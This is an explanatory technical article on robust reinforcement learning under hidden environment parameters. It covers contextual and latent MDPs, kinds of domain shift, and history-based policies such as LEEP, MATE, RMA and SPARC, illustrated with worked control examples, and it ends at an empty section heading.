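# Robust reinforcement learning under hidden environment parameters and shift between training and deployment

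## Environments with hidden parameters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Agents are usually trained in a simulator, in a laboratory or on past records, and then used somewhere else. The training and deployment environments can differ in quantities that no sensor measures, such as the friction of a floor, how a patient's body handles a drug, or how often a software tool fails. Robust reinforcement learning studies how to train agents that still act well despite such differences. Its mathematics starts from a single environment with fixed rules.

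### The Markov decision process

A wheeled robot carries parcels down a corridor and has to stop before a wall. Its state is its position and velocity. Its action is the command it sends to its motors and brakes several times a second. After each action it receives a reward, for example −1 while it is still on the way and −500 if it hits the wall. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and an episode is one run from start to finish.

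The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from five items: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, a transition function $P$ that gives the probability of each such move, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to an assumption about $P$. The current state and action suffice to fix the probabilities of the next state, so nothing that happened earlier improves the prediction. The score of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted return,

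$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the same expectation for an episode that starts there. A state close to the wall at high speed has a low value although nothing bad has happened yet, and in this way future consequences enter the present choice.

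A history-dependent policy can use everything observed so far in the episode, while a memoryless policy uses only the current observation. In one fixed MDP of this kind, some memoryless policy is always optimal.

Suppose the friction of the floor varies. A robot that locks its wheels at speed $v$ slides roughly $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. At 2 metres per second, it slides 0.34 metres on a dry floor with $\mu = 0.6$ and about 2 metres on an oily one with $\mu = 0.1$. If it brakes at that speed one metre from the wall, it stops safely on the dry floor but crashes on the oily one, even though its state and braking command are the same. Each friction coefficient gives a different transition function, and a robot that measures only position and velocity cannot tell which one applies.

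### Contextual, partially observable and latent MDPs

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced a model for this situation. A contextual MDP consists of a set of contexts $C$ and a function that assigns an MDP to each context $c$. These MDPs share the same states and actions, but each has its own transitions $P^c$, rewards $r^c$ and starting distribution. In the corridor, the context is the friction. The paper's motivating examples were diabetes patients, whose sugar levels develop differently with age and gender, and anonymous visitors to a website.

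One could instead add the friction to the state, alongside position and velocity. Hallak and colleagues thought this wasteful. A robot that starts on an oily floor never enters a state labelled "dry", so the enlarged model splits into disconnected parts, and a separate transition table for each context describes the same facts more compactly.

An environment with hidden context can be described as a partially observable MDP, an older model in which the agent receives an observation computed from the state instead of the state itself. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a contextual MDP as a partially observable MDP whose state is a pair $(s,c)$ and in which any transition that changes the context $c$ within an episode has probability zero. If the observation contains both $s$ and $c$, this is an ordinary MDP on a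 larger state space, but if it omits $c$, the problem is partially observable no matter how precisely the robot measures its position and speed.

A latent MDP adds a probability for each context and the condition that nobody ever tells the agent which one it has met. In the version of Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, there are $M$ MDPs with weights $w_1,\dots,w_M$. A random draw with these weights selects one of them at the start of every episode, and the agent seeks the policy that attains

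$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\mathbb{E}_m^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big]$$

over episodes of $H$ steps, where the maximum may run over history-dependent policies. Hallak and colleagues deliberately assumed no such weights. In their setting the context of an episode may come from a random draw, from an adversary, or in any other way.

An ordinary MDP is a contextual MDP with a single context, and a latent MDP is a contextual MDP with known weights and a hidden context. Every latent MDP is also a partially observable MDP in which the hidden part of the state stays fixed throughout the episode. In other partially observable MDPs, the hidden part can change during the episode, as when a pedestrian walks behind a corner. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Kwon and colleagues list five names under which earlier work had introduced their model, including "contextual MDP", and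 Kirk and colleagues make a distribution over contexts part of their definition of a contextual MDP.

The assumption that the context stays fixed during an episode can fail. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass to let somebody pass, which abruptly changes the friction partway through the episode. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) distinguishes between contexts drawn once per episode, contexts that evolve randomly during it, and contexts whose evolution depends on the agent's own states or actions. The definitions below assume that the context is drawn once per episode.

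### Context-aware and context-blind policies

A context-aware policy takes the context, or an estimate of it, as an input alongside the observation, while a context-blind policy gets neither. Biedenkapp gives a small example in which context and action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. An aware policy can earn 1 every time. If both contexts are equally likely, a blind policy earns one half on average whatever it does, at least on its first try, before it can learn from the reward.

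Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) generalise this in *Contextualize Me*. They call a policy optimal for a contextual MDP if it attains the best possible return in every context, and they show that such a policy is guaranteed to exist only if it takes the context as an input. Suppose two contexts have no optimal policy in common. Then there is some state, reachable in both, where the best actions differ. In the corridor, one such state is 2.5 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, where the robot should roll on if the floor is dry but should already be braking if it is oily. A memoryless blind policy does the same thing in both cases and so is wrong in one of them, while an aware policy can follow the best rule for each context.

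This result depends on two premises. First, the contexts must require conflicting actions at the same observation, which they do not if the camera shows the oil. Second, "optimal" must mean best in every context at once. This is a far stricter standard than the best average across contexts, and a blind policy can still achieve the best average among blind policies.

In practice, how much a policy loses by not observing a parameter depends on the parameter. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, trained policies to swing a simulated pendulum upright while its gravity, length and mass ranged from 0.1 to 2 times their standard values. Returns in this task are negative, and values closer to zero are better. When all three parameters varied, policies that received the true values averaged −384 and policies that did not averaged −575. When only the length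 varied, the averages were −160 and −348. When only the mass varied, they were much closer, at −148 and −175. Benjamins and colleagues also varied the pendulum's length, from 1 to 2.2 times the standard, but found no meaningful gain in average return from giving the agent its value. Their narrower range, which excluded very short pendulums, may explain the disagreement, though the two training protocols also differ in other ways.

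### Zero-shot transfer and fine-tuning

A domain is one condition of training or deployment, given by a context or a distribution over contexts. In fine-tuning, the agent collects data in a new domain over many episodes and uses it to adjust the policy. In zero-shot transfer, the agent uses its trained policy in the new domain without further training. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) states this condition as no gradient updates during evaluation, meaning that the neural network's weights stay fixed.

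A zero-shot agent can still adapt within an episode. In the definition of Kirk and colleagues, the policy may depend on the whole history of the current episode, and its score is the expected return of a single episode in the test contexts. A parcel robot therefore transfers zero-shot if it brakes lightly early in a run, detects a long slide and drives slowly for the rest of the run. Practising in the new corridor for a week would count as fine-tuning.

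Kirk and colleagues give three practical reasons for studying the stricter case. Current deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies with large neural networks, often needs too many trials and is not safe enough to learn from scratch in the real world. In high-stakes uses, each change to a policy might require verifying it again. An agent that will keep learning after deployment still has to perform acceptably at the start.

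### Kinds of domain shift

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate zero-shot transfer by taking the policy that maximises expected return under the training distribution over environment parameters and measuring its return under a different distribution. They also sort the parameters by where they enter a control system: the observation function (a replaced camera), the actuation function (a worn motor) or the transition function (the mass of an object, a friction constant). The choice of method depends as much on how the two distributions differ as on where the parameters enter.

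The mildest shift changes only how often the agent meets contexts it already knows. Suppose that driving fast earns a reward of 10 on a dry floor and −10 on an oily one, and driving slowly earns 4 on either. If 90 per cent of training floors are dry, a blind robot does best to drive fast, for an average of 8. In a building where half the floors are dry, driving fast averages 0, so the robot would do better to drive slowly. Driving fast is the better choice for a blind robot only when more than 70 per cent of floors are dry. An aware policy that drives fast on dry floors and slowly on oily ones is optimal at every mixture, so it has nothing to relearn when only the frequencies change.

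Reweighting the training data cannot cover contexts outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues describe an agent that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test at friction 0.2 is outside the training range. A test with both at 0.5 is an intermediate case, because the agent has trained on each value but never on both together. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard policy to generalise correctly to entirely new values without some built-in prior knowledge. How much performance suffers depends on the parameter. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent only on the standard pendulum, then varied one parameter at a time from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default. Performance barely changed when they varied the limits on starting angle and starting speed, but was much worse when they varied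 gravity, pendulum length, maximum speed or the length of the simulation step.

Observations can also change while the dynamics stay the same. A new camera may make the corridor look darker, or the lighting may change with the time of day. The robot still slides as far as before, and the best action in each underlying state is the same, but the mapping from pixels to state has changed. According to Kirk and colleagues, benchmarks that train on a single context and test on a wide variety concentrate on such visual changes, because generalizing from one context is otherwise very hard.

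The last kind leaves both the camera and the physics of sliding alone. Suppose that in the training buildings the glossy floors are the polished, slippery ones, and the robot has learned to slow down when it sees gloss. In the new building the gloss comes from a rubber coating with an excellent grip. What has changed is the correlation between a feature the robot observes and a cause it does not. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, give a compact version with a single decision per episode. There is a hidden cause $U$ and there are two observed features:

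$$X^1 = k_e U + \text{noise},\qquad X^2 = \alpha_e + \text{noise}.$$

The coefficients $k_e$ and $\alpha_e$ depend on the domain $e$. In every domain, the reward is $\beta_1 X^2 + U$ for action 0 and $\beta_2 X^2 - U$ for action 1, up to noise. In training $k_e = 1$, so a positive $X^1$ suggests a positive $U$, which favors action 0. In deployment $k_e = -1$, so a positive $X^1$ suggests a negative $U$, which favors action 1.

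The size of the damage is easy to work out in a simple case. With $\beta_1=\beta_2$ and all the random terms standard normal, following the sign of $X^1$ earns about 0.56 more per decision than ignoring it during training, and about 0.56 less after the flip. Saengkyongam and colleagues see the same structure in drug dosing, where the hidden cause is genetic and the domain is, roughly, the continent on which the data was collected. (In the literature on such one-step problems, called contextual bandits, "context" means the observed features, here $X^1$ and $X^2$. The hidden parameters of the domain are a different thing.)

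In real deployments, no label identifies what has changed since training. Iannotta and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to push boxes weighing between 0.1 and 1 kilogram, and also varied the friction. The blind policy, which did not receive mass or friction as input, succeeded in 93 per cent of simulated trials and 69 per cent of trials on the physical arm. The real boxes weighed between 283 and 824 grams, well inside the training range, so the drop must come from some other difference between the simulator and the laboratory.

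### Three objectives

Write $V(\pi,c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. A policy has one such number for every context, and a designer has to decide how to turn them into a single score. One answer is the average over a distribution $p$ of contexts:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\big[V(\pi,c)\big].$$

This is the objective of a latent MDP, with $p$ given by the weights $w_m$. It is also the objective of domain randomisation, which means training on simulated environments repeatedly sampled from a chosen distribution.

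A designer who does not trust any particular $p$ can name a set $\mathcal{U}$ of contexts, the uncertainty set, and score the policy by the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{c\in\mathcal{U}}\ V(\pi,c).$$

For a given policy and a finite $\mathcal{U}$, the worst-case score over single contexts equals the average score under the least favourable probability distribution $p$ on $\mathcal{U}$. This is because an average is never below its smallest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) uses this equivalence in its proofs. Robust MDPs apply the same worst-case idea to a set of transition functions. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines the robust return of a policy as its worst expected return over that set. Most work assumes the set is rectangular, which means that the worst transitions may be chosen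 separately for each state.

The remaining objective restricts the policy instead of changing the weights. Let $\Pi_{\text{inv}}$ be the set of invariant policies, those that use only features whose relation to the reward, or to the best action, is the same in every domain. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of training domains, with $V(\pi,d)$ the expected return in domain $d$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{inv}}}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}} V(\pi,d).$$

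In the example with the flipped correlation, an invariant policy can use $X^2$ but not $X^1$, however useful $X^1$ looks in the training data. Saengkyongam and colleagues use a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, to identify the permitted features.

None of the three formulas specifies whether the policy is allowed to use its memory of the episode. In the corridor example, this choice can matter as much as the objective, because a robot that remembers how far it slid when it first braked has some information about how slippery the floor is.

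## Policies that infer the context from experience

Remembering the episode so far improves the score only a little in some problems, but in others no memoryless rule of a natural kind works. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the latter that is small enough to solve by hand.

### A system that needs memory

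The state $x_t$ is a single number that the controller should keep near zero, such as a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. It changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad a\in\{1.1,\,-1.1\},$$

where $u_t$ is the action and $a$ is the hidden context. If the controller does nothing, the state grows by 10 per cent a step in both systems. It keeps its sign when $a=1.1$ and flips it at every step when $a=-1.1$.

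Under a memoryless rule $u_t=k\,x_t$, the state follows $x_{t+1}=(a+k)x_t$ and shrinks only if $|a+k|<1$. For $a=1.1$ this requires $k$ between −2.1 and −0.1, and for $a=-1.1$ it requires $k$ between 0.1 and 2.1. The two ranges do not overlap, so no single $k$ stabilises both systems.

Now let the action depend on the previous state instead, with $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$. The state follows $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t-0.21\,x_{t-1}$, and trying solutions of the form $x_t=z^t$ gives

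$$z^2-a z+0.21=0,\qquad z=\frac{a\pm\sqrt{a^2-0.84}}{2}.$$

The roots are about 0.85 and 0.25 for $a=1.1$, and −0.85 and −0.25 for $a=-1.1$. Every solution is a combination of powers of its system's two roots, and all four roots have absolute value below 1, so the state decays to zero in both systems. Starting from 1, the state's absolute value goes to 1.1, 1.0, 0.87, 0.75 and 0.64 in both systems, with alternating signs when $a=-1.1$.

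The rule works because the previous state provides the missing sign. Once the larger root dominates, $x_{t-1}$ is about $x_t/0.85$ in the first system and $-x_t/0.85$ in the second. The same formula therefore acts like $k=-0.25$ in the first and $k=+0.25$ in the second, each within the range its system needs. The controller never estimates $a$, and its one coefficient never changes.

A rule that remembers only one earlier state cannot always stabilise two systems at once. For any rule $u_t=K_0x_t+K_1x_{t-1}$, the two roots add up to $a+K_0$, so stability requires $|a+K_0|<2$. No such rule can stabilise both $a=2$ and $a=-2$, because $K_0$ would have to be negative for the first and positive for the second. Fujinami and colleagues handled this case, with random noise added, using a rule that depends on the current state and the four before it. They also looked for one rule to balance ten sampled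 linearised inverted pendulums, with masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5. Performance improved substantially only once the memory reached five states. Their algorithm starts with a single state and lengthens the memory when progress stalls, because no general procedure can decide how much memory a common rule needs for three or more systems. Their proof that this kind of training finds the best rule covers only systems that lie close together.

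### Acting on a belief

A different kind of controller keeps a probability for each possible context and updates it at every step. Add standard normal noise to the scalar system and start from even odds. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{P(a=1.1\mid\text{data})}{P(a=-1.1\mid\text{data})}=2.2\sum_{\tau<t}x_\tau\,(x_{\tau+1}-u_\tau).$$

The term $x_{\tau+1}-u_\tau$ is the part of the new state that the action did not cause. If it has the same sign as $x_\tau$, that is evidence for $a=1.1$. Once the evidence strongly favours one value of $a$, the controller can set $u_t=-a\,x_t$ and cancel everything but the noise in one step, whereas the fixed rule removes about 15 per cent of the state per step. However, when $a=1.1$, each step adds $2.42\,x_\tau^2$ to the log-odds on average, so a state held close to zero yields almost no information about $a$.

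Rantzer (2019), in *Minimax Adaptive Control for State Matrix with Unknown Sign*, derived an optimal controller for this type of system without assuming any prior probabilities. An adversary chooses the sign and the disturbances, and pays a penalty for large disturbances. For $a=\pm1$, with equal costs on state and action and a suitable penalty, the optimal rule is

$$u_t=\mathrm{sat}\!\left(\frac{3.93\sum_{\tau<t}(u_\tau-x_{\tau+1})\,x_\tau}{x_t^2}\right)0.698\,x_t,$$

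where sat cuts its argument off at −1 and 1. The sum is the same evidence as in the log-odds, with its sign reversed. At the first step it is zero and the controller does nothing. Once its size exceeds about a quarter of $x_t^2$, the controller acts as if it knew the sign, and until then it acts in the right direction with reduced force. So something very like a belief appears in the solution of a purely worst-case problem. Such closed forms are rare. Fujinami and colleagues note that finding the best policy among all history-dependent ones is generally intractable, which is why they restrict themselves to linear rules with a short memory.

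### Limited training data as a hidden context

In the scalar system the context is hidden because no sensor measures it. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training data also hides the context, even when the observation contains everything the agent needs. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. Each zoo has a hand-drawn map that identifies the right enclosure, and with enough practice the robot reads every map in the training zoos correctly. It can also peek through the windows, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. Ordinary training favours the map, but peeking is the better policy in a new zoo if the robot misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps.

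Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data and $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$ the posterior probability that the true environment is the MDP $\mathcal{M}$. Each $\mathcal{M}$ is a complete hypothesis about the environment, for example a full rule for reading maps. The epistemic POMDP (a partially observable MDP whose hidden part reflects the agent's ignorance) is the latent MDP over these possibly infinitely many hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A policy's return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, provided that the true environment was drawn from the prior used to compute the posterior. Nobody can write down such a prior for tasks with camera images, so for those tasks the result is more useful for guiding design than as a guarantee.

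Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game built on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten categories. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its category. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and continues with the same picture until it is right or has used 20 guesses. They trained a deep Q-network, a standard method that learns the value of each action, on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed right the first time or repeated the same wrong answer until the episode ended. Two variants performed equally well in training and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the categories in order of probability.

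Suppose that, given the training data, a picture has a 2/3 probability of showing a sneaker, 1/6 of showing a sandal and 1/6 of showing an ankle boot. A policy that always answers "sneaker" is wrong 20 times in a row in a third of such cases, which averages to 6.7 wrong guesses per picture. The optimal policy tries the labels in order of probability and makes only $\tfrac16\cdot1+\tfrac16\cdot2=0.5$ wrong guesses on average. It needs memory to keep track of the labels it has tried, because the picture looks the same after every guess.

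A memoryless agent has to randomise. If it picks label $y$ with probability $\pi_y$, and the label's true probability is $p_y$, the expected number of wrong guesses without a time limit is $\sum_y p_y(1/\pi_y-1)$. Minimising this with the $\pi_y$ adding up to 1 gives $\pi_y\propto\sqrt{p_y}$. Here the agent should guess "sneaker" half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, which gives 1.67 wrong guesses on average. Guessing in proportion to $p_y$ gives 2, no better than guessing uniformly.

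Adding randomness in every state does not reproduce this behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues construct a decision tree whose goal is either the leftmost or the rightmost leaf, with equal probability. A good memoryless policy picks left or right with equal probability at the top and then keeps going in that direction, so it reaches the goal on half of its descents. In a tree of 20 levels, a policy that also turns the other way with probability 0.1 at each lower level reaches the goal on less than 7 per cent of descents.

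In another of their constructions, the best memoryless policy takes an action that is optimal in neither possible environment. One of two risky actions gives a reward of 1 per step and the other −2, and the environment determines which is which. A third action always gives 0. Without memory, each risky action averages −0.5, so the safe action is best. An agent that remembers its rewards can try a risky action once to learn which one gives 1. The first try loses 0.5 on average, but the agent then receives 1 on every later step, so trying is worthwhile for any discount factor above one third.

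### A first ensemble method

Computing the posterior is out of reach for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). They train four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels. A level may appear several times in one resample and not at all in another. The four policies agree where the training data settles what to do and tend to differ where it does not. Policy $\pi_i$ minimises

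$$\mathcal{L}^{RL}(\pi_i)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\max_j\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss of PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The second penalises disagreement with the combined policy, which gives each action the highest probability that any of the four members assigns to it and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If two members put 0.9 on opposite actions, the combined policy chooses evenly between them, but if both put 0.9 on the same action, it keeps that preference. The penalty comes from a lower bound on the combined policy's return, namely the members' average return minus a term that grows with their disagreement. LEEP's final policy is memoryless, so it hedges in uncertain states but does not rule out options as it tries them.

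In 2021 Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with plain PPO on four games from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. They chose games in which earlier work had found a large drop in score from training levels to new ones. Both methods trained on 200 levels at the easy setting, with five random seeds. LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained random policy, which did not happen with LEEP. An ensemble without the disagreement penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so the penalty added to the benefit of using several networks.

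### Learned memories

An adaptive policy needs some representation of its experience so far. Write $x_i=(s_{i-1},a_{i-1},r_{i-1},s_i)$ for the $i$-th transition of an episode. Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, start from the known result that an optimal policy for a hidden, fixed context needs only the current state and the posterior

$$p(c\mid x_{1:t})\ \propto\ p(c)\prod_{i=1}^{t}p(s_i,r_{i-1}\mid s_{i-1},a_{i-1},c).$$

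Calculating the exact probability of each context from experience requires the transition probabilities for every context, which a learning agent does not have. One family of methods trains a separate module to estimate the context. Another trains a memory network together with the policy to maximise return, so training determines what the memory retains.

Recurrent networks and transformers are both standard choices for the policy's memory. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, updates a fixed-size summary after each step, so the computation per step stays constant. However, training it over long episodes is often unstable, and the steps cannot be processed in parallel. A transformer keeps the earlier transitions available and reweights them at each step. It can be trained on all steps in parallel and retains information well over long stretches, but its total computation over an episode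 grows with the square of the episode's length.

MATE (Memory of Accumulated Transition Embeddings) exploits a feature of the posterior that both networks ignore. The posterior is a product, so the order of the transitions makes no difference to it. Hwang and colleagues therefore pass each transition through a small network $E$ and add up the results:

$$m_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}E(x_i).$$

The log-odds of the scalar system are a memory of this form, with $E=2.2\,x_\tau(x_{\tau+1}-u_\tau)$. Each new step requires one addition, and training can process all steps in parallel. Because the sum grows with time, Hwang and colleagues add a learned offset and rescale the result to a fixed length. Without the offset, the memory would be the same whether the agent saw a transition once or twice, and the agent could not tell how much evidence it has.

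They prove that some policy reading $m_t$ matches the optimal one if the memory has $2nT+1$ entries, where $n$ is the number of entries in a transition and $T$ the episode length. The proof assumes that transitions stay within a bounded range, that the optimal policy is continuous, and that the context is fixed and does not affect the starting state. For $n=20$ and $T=200$ this size is 8,001, while the networks in the experiments have a width of 128 or 256. Addition can therefore, in principle, keep everything essential, but whether training finds a good $E$ has to be tested by experiment.

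Hwang and colleagues compared MATE with a one-layer LSTM and a one-layer GPT-2 transformer at matched sizes. On four simulated walking and running tasks with a hidden direction, target speed or set of body parameters, all three learned at about the same speed and reached similar returns. On Meta-World ML10, in which a robot arm faces one of ten manipulation tasks without being told which, MATE reached higher returns than the other two. The test used the same ten tasks as training, so it measures recognition of familiar tasks.

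The T-Maze tests isolate memory. The agent sees a cue, walks down a corridor and has to turn towards the goal that the cue indicated. The optimal return is 1.0, and the best memoryless policy gets 0.5. When the cue was at the starting point, MATE and GPT-2 achieved the optimal return for episodes of 200 to 600 steps, while the LSTM did worse in longer episodes. In a harder version, the cue lies one step behind the start, and the agent first receives a false cue. MATE maintained its performance, GPT-2 scored lower than before, and the LSTM maintained its performance up to 400 steps but did worse at 600. Each method's results come from the better of two training runs, which are too few to rank the three with confidence.

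Memory that ignores the order of steps depends on the context staying fixed. If the context changes partway through an episode, a plain sum weights the steps before the change as heavily as those after it.

### Encoders trained with the true context

A simulator contains the true context, so a designer can use it during training. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu et al., 2021) does this in two phases for a four-legged robot of about 12 kilograms. In the first phase, an encoder $\mu$ compresses 17 environment parameters $e$, including friction, load and the strength of each motor, into eight numbers $z=\mu(e)$. Reinforcement learning trains this encoder together with a policy that takes the robot's state, its previous action and $z$ as inputs. Because $e$ is unavailable on a real robot, the second phase trains a history module $\phi$ to estimate $z$ from the history $h$ of the last 50 states and actions (half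 a second), by minimising $\|\phi(h)-z\|^2$.

In the second phase, Kumar and colleagues let the robot walk with the module's current estimates of $z$, which are poor at first, and train the module to predict the true $z$. If the robot always walked with the true $z$, the training data would include only smooth walking and none of the stumbles that the module's errors cause.

In simulated tests with parameter ranges slightly wider than in training, the robot with the history module completed 73.5 per cent of episodes. It inferred the context from half a second of movement, and succeeded only slightly less often than with the true $z$ (76.2 per cent). A policy trained across the same variations without any context input completed 62.4 per cent, and a version that estimated all 17 parameters instead of the eight-number code completed 56.5 per cent. Kumar and colleagues conclude that recovering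 the exact parameters is difficult and unnecessary, since the code only has to lead to the right action. The parameters in these tests changed at random within episodes, so a short memory was an advantage. With no further training, the physical robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-wrapped feet in 90 per cent of runs, and two components of the estimated code shifted when the robot began to slip.

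*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) merges the two phases. SPARC (single-phase adaptation for robust control) simultaneously trains an expert policy that receives the true context and an adapter policy that receives the last 50 observations and actions. The adapter's history module learns to reproduce the expert's context code while that code is still changing. The adapter copies all its other layers from the expert, and it chooses the actions during training. The designer no longer has to choose when to freeze the expert, and training can continue indefinitely.

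They tested it in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. An anomaly detector ranked about 500 cars by how unusual they were, based on features such as mass, length and drive train. The policies trained on the most ordinary 80 per cent and then drove the most unusual 20 per cent, which included a go-kart and a pickup truck. The table gives the percentage of these roughly 100 cars that completed a lap, averaged over three seeds. The number in brackets is the lap time divided by that of the game's built-in driver, with a value of 2 for a car that never finished.

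| Policy (inputs when driving) | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 95.2 (1.064) | 81.9 (1.175) | 100 (0.956) |
| Observation and history, trained directly | 92.6 (1.083) | 86.7 (1.120) | 99.3 (0.955) |
| RMA, two phases (observation and history) | 97.1 (1.056) | 78.0 (1.300) | 100 (0.967) |
| SPARC (observation and history) | 98.1 (1.049) | 89.0 (1.120) | 100 (0.963) |
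| Oracle (observation and true context) | 90.9 (1.135) | 89.6 (1.118) | 85.3 (1.135) |

SPARC completed laps with more cars than any other policy without the true context, but its lead over RMA at Grand Valley was only about one car. On the Nürburgring, its lap times were indistinguishable from those of the policy trained directly on history, and at Catalunya even the observation-only policy was faster. SPARC was more robust to unusual cars, but on familiar ones its average lap times were slightly slower than the observation-only policy's on all three tracks.

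A second test varied the engine power and mass of one car between 75 and 125 per cent of normal in training, and between 50 and 150 per cent in testing. Outside the training range, SPARC finished 99.9 per cent of settings, RMA 99.2 per cent and the observation-only policy 98.8 per cent. Results were mixed for simulated walkers in wind, which were tested with five seeds at up to twice the training range. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SPARC's average return was 10,018, against 9,034 for RMA and 5,725 for the observation-only policy. On Hopper, SPARC scored 1,348, slightly below the policy trained directly on history, which scored 1,367. On Walker2d, the difference between SPARC (2,528) and the observation-only policy (2,496) was within the error.

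The most informative test was unplanned. In March 2025 the game's developers changed its physics in a way that no context variable described. A longer version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), reports how policies trained before the update drove after it. With unfamiliar cars at Grand Valley, SPARC's completion rate fell from 98.1 to 97.1 per cent. RMA fell from 95.2 to 81.6, the observation-only policy from 93.2 to 74.8, and the policy trained directly on history from 94.2 to 72.8. That last policy received the same inputs as SPARC but dropped the most, so how a policy learns to use history matters a great deal. SPARC has not yet run on a physical robot.

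### When experience does not reveal the context

All these methods can infer the context only from its effect on what the agent observes. If two contexts give the same probability for every transition in the episode so far, the odds between them stay at their prior value. For example, a robot that rolls down the corridor at constant speed learns next to nothing about how far it would slide. No memory architecture can solve this problem, because the agent's observations don't contain the information it needs.

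The ambiguity is harmless when the contexts call for the same action. For example, a heavier load and weaker motors may slow a leg in the same way and need the same correction, so the policy doesn't have to tell them apart. Kumar and colleagues give this as one reason why a compressed code can work where explicit parameter estimates fail. But if two contexts look alike until the moment they require different actions, the ambiguity is harmful and memory doesn't help, just as it wouldn't help in the guessing game if the agent had only one guess.

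### Costly and irreversible probing

An agent can often gather the missing evidence by acting, at some loss of reward. Suppose a robot must stop before a wall, and one floor in ten is oily. Braking late on an oily floor causes a crash, which carries a penalty of 500, while braking early adds ten steps with a penalty of 1 each. The average penalty is 50 if the robot always brakes late and 10 if it always brakes early. A short test brake far from the wall, with a penalty of 2, lowers the average to 3 because the robot then brakes early only on the oily floors. If the robot could feel a slide only when braking hard in the last metre, the test would come too late, and it would do best to brake early every time.

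In the scalar system evidence about $a$ arrives unasked whenever the state is away from zero. Fujinami and colleagues also describe a system in which the action itself has an unknown effect:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+b\,u_t+w_t,\qquad b\in\{1.1,\,-1.1\},$$

where $w_t$ is noise. Doing nothing here reveals nothing about $b$. They state that no linear controller stabilises both versions, however long its memory, and a short argument shows why. Write the controller as a ratio of polynomials $n(z)/d(z)$, with the leading coefficient of $d$ equal to 1. The closed loop then has the characteristic polynomial $(z-1)d(z)-b\,n(z)$. If all its roots are smaller than 1 in size, it must be positive at $z=1$, where its value is $-b\,n(1)$. That cannot be positive for both signs of $b$. A controller has to do something nonlinear, such as pushing once, observing which way the state moves, and choosing its direction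 accordingly. With standard normal noise, a push of size 1 shifts the log-odds by 2.42 on average. Rantzer singles out this case as one in which the controller must explore actively.

Whether a learned policy probes for the context depends on its training. In RMA and SPARC, reinforcement learning improves a policy that already receives the true context, so it has no reason to look for it. The history module learns to interpret whatever the resulting behaviour reveals. In the T-Maze with the cue behind the start, an expert that knew the goal would walk straight towards it, and a module trained to imitate its code would never receive the cue. A memory trained directly on return, like MATE or the LSTM, can learn to step back for the cue first, because this raises the return.

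Probing may also damage the agent. Kumar and colleagues point out that a legged robot placed on rocks without a suitable policy would fall often, and that even three to five minutes of trial walking might be infeasible. Their robot instead gathers its evidence from ordinary steps, which works for walking because every step is informative and the robot can recover from most errors.

### Contexts outside the training range

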